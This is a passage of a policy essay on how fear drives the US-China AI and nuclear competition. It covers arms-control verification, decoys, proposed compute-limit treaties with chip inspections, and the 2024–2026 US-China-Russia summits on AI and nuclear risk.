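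These statements do not prove that fear of China caused the decisions. The administration has cut regulation in many industries where it faced no such race, so it might have done the same for AI. AI companies also stood to benefit. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI argued that some restrictions, including those on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in its race with China. Like the Air Force of the 1950s, which knew more about bombers than Congress did, the companies know more about their own systems than most officials do, and they too benefit when the threat looks serious.

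Decisions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of what it fears. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, saying it wanted to keep them from helping China's armed forces. The restrictions reduced American companies' sales. But in December 2025, three days before his order on state laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology, but a government that mainly feared a Chinese superintelligence would still have had good reason to refuse the sales.

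In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to recognise where it lagged in AI and become self-reliant, including in advanced chips. That July Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Days later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips.

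In these cases the stated fear was of depending on American technology that the United States could withhold or control. None of the three officials or agencies said that China had to reach superintelligence before the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were in such a race, at least in public.

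A rival could have a secret programme that its public behaviour does not reveal. The Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons programme for almost two decades, although a project that needed enormous data centres would be harder to hide. Some Chinese companies also have ambitions that would worry US planners. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly named superintelligence as a goal.

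Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. The evidence that China has responded to American chip controls is clearer. China was already trying to make its own advanced chips before 2022, but the controls gave it a stronger reason to hurry and showed its leaders how dependence on foreign suppliers could harm the country.

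## What lowers the fear, and when it fails

Some measures, unlike chip controls, aim to lower fear directly. A treaty can give each side better evidence about the other, and an intelligence agency can draw more careful conclusions from that evidence. A force that would survive an attack makes a wrong estimate of the rival's capabilities less dangerous.

### Counting each other's missiles

Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union without its permission. In May 1972, the two superpowers accepted each other's satellites in the ABM Treaty and in an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side would use its own satellites and sensors, or "national technical means", to check the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, and not to deliberately hide weapons in ways that would make checking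 harder. Unlike Open Skies, the arrangement did not require either side to let the other's aircraft in.

Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Later treaties added inspections and exchanges of data. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished the Pershing II and its Soviet counterparts, inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in each country. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged figures twice a year, told each other when they moved missiles, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

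At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile to check. If a state has secretly added warheads to a share *s* of its missiles, the chance of catching it in *n* random checks is:

*1 − (1 − s)^n*

If a rival cheats on 10% of its missiles, ten checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, and twenty have an 88% chance. If it cheats on only 1%, it has about a 90% chance of escaping ten checks, but it gains very few warheads.

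Much of this evidence was lost before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, though it said it would respect the limits. Two years later the US State Department could report only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024.

New START expired in February 2026, ending its limits and the promise not to interfere with satellites. The satellites still work, but planners have to allow for more warheads. If a rival has 300 missiles that carry one warhead each but have room for three, a worst-case planner now has to count 900. President Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

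It is hard to show that verification lowers fear, because governments agree to most of it when fear is already falling. The deepest arms cuts came as the Cold War was ending. The 1972 agreements are a harder test because the rivalry continued, and their results were mixed. The ABM Treaty removed much of the uncertainty about Soviet missile defences. But four years later, Team B and the intelligence agencies could both count Soviet launchers and still disagreed about their purpose.

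### Why transparency can frighten the weaker side

Geist and Lohn describe how better intelligence could start a virtuous circle. A state that can see an attack coming needs fewer weapons to reassure its allies, and its rival has less to fear from a smaller arsenal. But they think this would work only if both sides had equally good intelligence, neither wanted to attack, and both were right to trust their systems. A state whose intelligence was falling behind would probably feel unacceptably vulnerable and become more suspicious.

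*Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, gives the example of North Korea's mobile missiles. If North Korea believed the United States could track and destroy them, it might treat any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace as a threat to them, whatever the aircraft's real task. China has objected to an American missile defence radar in South Korea on similar grounds. The United States says the system is there to stop North Korean missiles, but China fears the radar could gather information about Chinese missile tests.

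Much depends on whether a state reveals how many weapons it has or where they are. The 1991 START treaty let the United States count the mobile launchers of the Soviet Union, and later Russia, without learning where they would be in a crisis. In peacetime, the launchers had to stay in restricted areas of up to five square kilometres, with no more than ten in each, so that they could be counted. In a crisis, they could disperse over a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres. A weapon that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres could hit all ten in a restricted area, but covering the whole deployment area would take more than 4,400 such weapons.

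A state with few weapons may not want to reveal even how many it has. If a cautious rival thinks the state has between 100 and 300 missiles, it has to plan an attack against 300. If the state published the true figure of 100, the rival could plan for 200 fewer missiles and would know when it had found them all. Such a state can more easily accept measures that don't reveal how many weapons it has or where they are, such as advance notice of missile tests. China gave the United States such notice in September 2024, before a long-range test over the Pacific.

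### Making estimates less frightening

Agencies can also change how they turn evidence into estimates. In 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American agencies now attach numbers to such words, so that "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. They also state their confidence in a judgement separately.

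Some evidence suggests that forecasts are more accurate when stated as numbers. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts from a tournament that American intelligence sponsored between 2011 and 2015, in which volunteers gave exact probabilities for world events. They found that rounding the forecasts off to a few verbal categories made them less accurate. But most of the questions concerned events within about a year, and a forecast of a rival's weapons may have to look ten years ahead.

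Intelligence agencies can also be wrong when they say they are confident. In October 2002 the American agencies reported with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented on the nuclear programme.

That dissent shows the value and the limits of competing analyses. The CIA was also right about the Tallinn line, and the Army and Navy came closest on the missile gap. In each case somebody inside the government had a better answer, but leaders had no reliable way to know whose it was. An outside team can make matters worse if its members mostly share one view, as Team B's did. Formal techniques have also had modest results. When David Mandel and colleagues (2018) tested 50 intelligence analysts, those who used a standard method for comparing hypotheses were no more accurate than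 the others. Averaging several analysts' judgements helped much more.

Asking when a rival could have a weapon, as well as whether it could work, can prevent some unnecessary hedges. Suppose a countermeasure takes eight years to build, and a government can start now or in four years. If it starts now, protection would begin in year eight instead of year twelve. The earlier start helps only if the rival has the weapon before year twelve. Suppose analysts put the chance of that at 3%, and the chance that the weapon ever appears at 50%. A planner who asked only whether the weapon could work would start at once, but the government may do better to wait and collect evidence.

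An estimated date can be badly wrong, as it was for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Analysts therefore need to give a range of dates and say what signs they would expect to see before the weapon appears. Missile analysts identified one such sign when they worked out how many construction workers a large Soviet programme would need. No comparable test shows how well the method works for weapons a decade away.

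### Forces that survive without threatening

A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate can tolerate being wrong about its rival. Its force will frighten the rival least if that force can survive an attack but cannot destroy the rival's missiles. The Polaris submarines of the 1960s came close to this because they were hard to find and their missiles were too inaccurate to be much use against hardened silos. The Trident II missile, which entered service in 1990, was accurate enough to destroy silos, which made missile submarines more threatening.

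The MX plan shows how a missile force can become both harder to destroy and more threatening. In 1979 President Carter planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. At two warheads per shelter, the Soviet Union would have needed 9,200 warheads to be sure of destroying them all. Engineers designed openings in the shelter roofs so that Soviet satellites could check that most shelters were empty. But each MX carried ten accurate warheads, so the 200 missiles could have attacked every Soviet silo. President Reagan cancelled the shelters in 1981.

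China has roughly 320 new missile silos, and the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. The rest may stay empty, but American planners cannot count on that and may prepare for 320 missiles.

A retaliatory weapon can also look like something worse. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably intended Status-6 as a last-resort means of retaliation, but Western observers took it for a "cobalt bomb", a weapon designed to poison large areas with radiation.

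#### Decoys

If AI makes mobile launchers easier to find, decoys could restore some confidence in them. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, and an attacker needs five warheads for each target. If the attacker's program can distinguish every launcher from every decoy, 500 warheads are enough. If it misclassifies 30% of the decoys as launchers, the attacker needs 1,100. If it cannot distinguish them at all, the attacker needs 2,500, more than the United States has deployed.

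Edward Geist foresees a "deception-dominant" world, in which putting false data into a rival's systems is easier than detecting it, according to a summary of his view by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. They warn that this would also weaken confidence in deterrence as states now practise it. A government that could fool its rival's sensors would have to wonder whether its own sensors were being fooled too.

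Decoys also make treaties harder to verify. A decoy that a targeting program mistakes for a launcher will probably also look like one in the satellite images used to check an agreement, so the rival may count 500 launchers where there are 100. START's rules for mobile launchers suggest a compromise in which a state could show its real launchers in peacetime and bring out decoys only when it disperses the launchers in a crisis.

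Participants in RAND's third workshop preferred to attack the sensors and communications that a tracking program relies on. Doing so could be dangerous, because some American satellites give warning of both conventional and nuclear attacks. CSIS notes that a state disabling one of these satellites for a conventional campaign could appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

#### Keeping weapons at a distance

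Geist and Lohn give no figure for the distance they would keep between such weapons and mobile launchers. Any figure would depend on the weapon's speed and how much time the launchers needed to escape:

| Weapon | Assumed average speed | Distance for 10 minutes' flight | Distance for 30 minutes' flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 150 km/h | 25 km | 75 km |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 900 km/h | 150 km | 450 km |
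| Hypersonic missile | 6,000 km/h | 1,000 km | 3,000 km |

Both sides might accept a limit of 450 kilometres, since it would seldom interfere with existing bases. A limit of 3,000 kilometres around Chinese launchers would cover Japan and South Korea, where the United States keeps forces for other reasons. China would gain far more from it than the United States, so Washington would probably want something in return.

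Checking the limit would be fairly easy for large launchers at known bases. It would be much harder for submarines carrying cruise missiles, because proving they were far enough away could reveal their location. Small weapons are even harder to check. Shaw and colleagues recount that in June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian lorries parked nearby, and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers.

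### What inspectors could count in AI

Verifying nuclear treaties depends on large objects that few countries can make. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that such checks, which rely on physical evidence and observable activities, work less well for AI.

| Item | What outsiders could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
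| Advanced chips | Factory output, sales and perhaps location | Smuggled chips and what each chip is computing |
| Data centres | Size, power supply and cooling | The purpose of the work inside |
| Sensor platforms | Numbers and orbits of satellites, numbers of large aircraft | How well software interprets their data |
| Model weights | Very little | Copies, theft and secret changes |
| Targeting software | Very little | Its accuracy and its list of targets |

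Participants in Geist and Lohn's 2017 workshops thought that states could monitor sensor platforms even if they could not monitor the AI itself. Some AI researchers suggested controlling the few factories that made the necessary chips, but many others were sceptical.

Recent proposals build on the idea of controlling chips. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty. It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit well below what the largest models already use. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

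An H100 running at a realistic rate performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the proposed limit in about a month, and 100,000 chips could complete a run a hundred times larger in the same time. Outsiders could find a site that size from its power supply. But a program that recognises vehicles in satellite pictures might need only a thousandth of the limit, which a single chip could manage in a month, so a treaty on large models could slow a race to superintelligence without affecting the search for mobile launchers.

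Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In one design, a device records the data passing through a data centre, and the owner declares what work the data represents. Inspectors choose a few moments at random and repeat the work declared for those moments on sealed computers that both sides trust. If the results do not match, the declaration was false. The owner would not have to hand over its weights, but both sides would have to be sure that the sealed computers could not leak them.

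Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND (2025) proposed combining several such methods in six layers. These include security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protections for employees who report violations. A state would then have to defeat several different checks to hide a large project. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

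These checks could alarm the weaker side too. Chinese officials already distrust American chips, so a monitoring device would have to come from a supplier both governments trusted, or both would have to inspect its design thoroughly.

For nuclear forces, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use, along with independent audits. It also calls for technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear war. A rival could learn from the reports which tasks a government said it had given to AI, but would still have to trust that the reports were complete, and no government is likely to let foreign auditors examine its launch procedures.

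### The talks from 2024 to 2026

Governments have so far agreed mostly on principles. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments said that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but the statement was new for China, which had not joined the more than 60 countries that endorsed the same principle at a conference on military AI in 2024. Clubic, citing The New York Times, reports that no official talks on AI in nuclear decisions followed.

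The principle of human control over launch decisions leaves most of the danger in place, because AI could still find the targets and the rival would still fear for its missiles. Kimball adds that there is no agreed definition of human control and no means of enforcing it.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)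 noted that it was also unclear which incidents would count and what information each side would share.

A communication channel between the United States and China could help if one side's AI system caused damage that the other side mistook for an attack. It would do less to reduce each side's fear of what the other was building. Trump said after the summit that he did not want to open American AI to China because the United States was ahead by at least a year.

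The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with Vladimir Putin as well. Only the meeting of all three produced a joint statement on nuclear weapons:

| Meeting | Agreed text | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Separate accounts with a matching commitment | Human control of nuclear use | Human control of nuclear use |
| Washington, September 2026 | Separate accounts | AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | The same, plus a planned memorandum on military crises |
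| Shenzhen, Trump and Xi | Separate accounts | A human involved in any major military operation; "joint guardrails" on AI | AI always under human control; closer cooperation on AI |
| Shenzhen, all three leaders | Dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation; a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" | Trump spoke of reducing nuclear weapons | Xi called for their eventual prohibition |

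Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the American claim about military AI the next day. He described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is broader and vaguer. It quotes Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military operations. The two governments may have understood the conversation differently, and there is no published text to show what they agreed.

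Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's remote use of advanced chips.

The three-way statement contains no steps towards limiting nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev first used its wording on nuclear war in 1985, and the five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The dialogue is new, however. China and the United States had not held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control since November 2023. China declined to continue after that meeting because of American arms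 sales to Taiwan.

Limits would be harder to agree on than a dialogue. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still expects the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits of its own. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks. That could be a sign of flexibility, but Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do.
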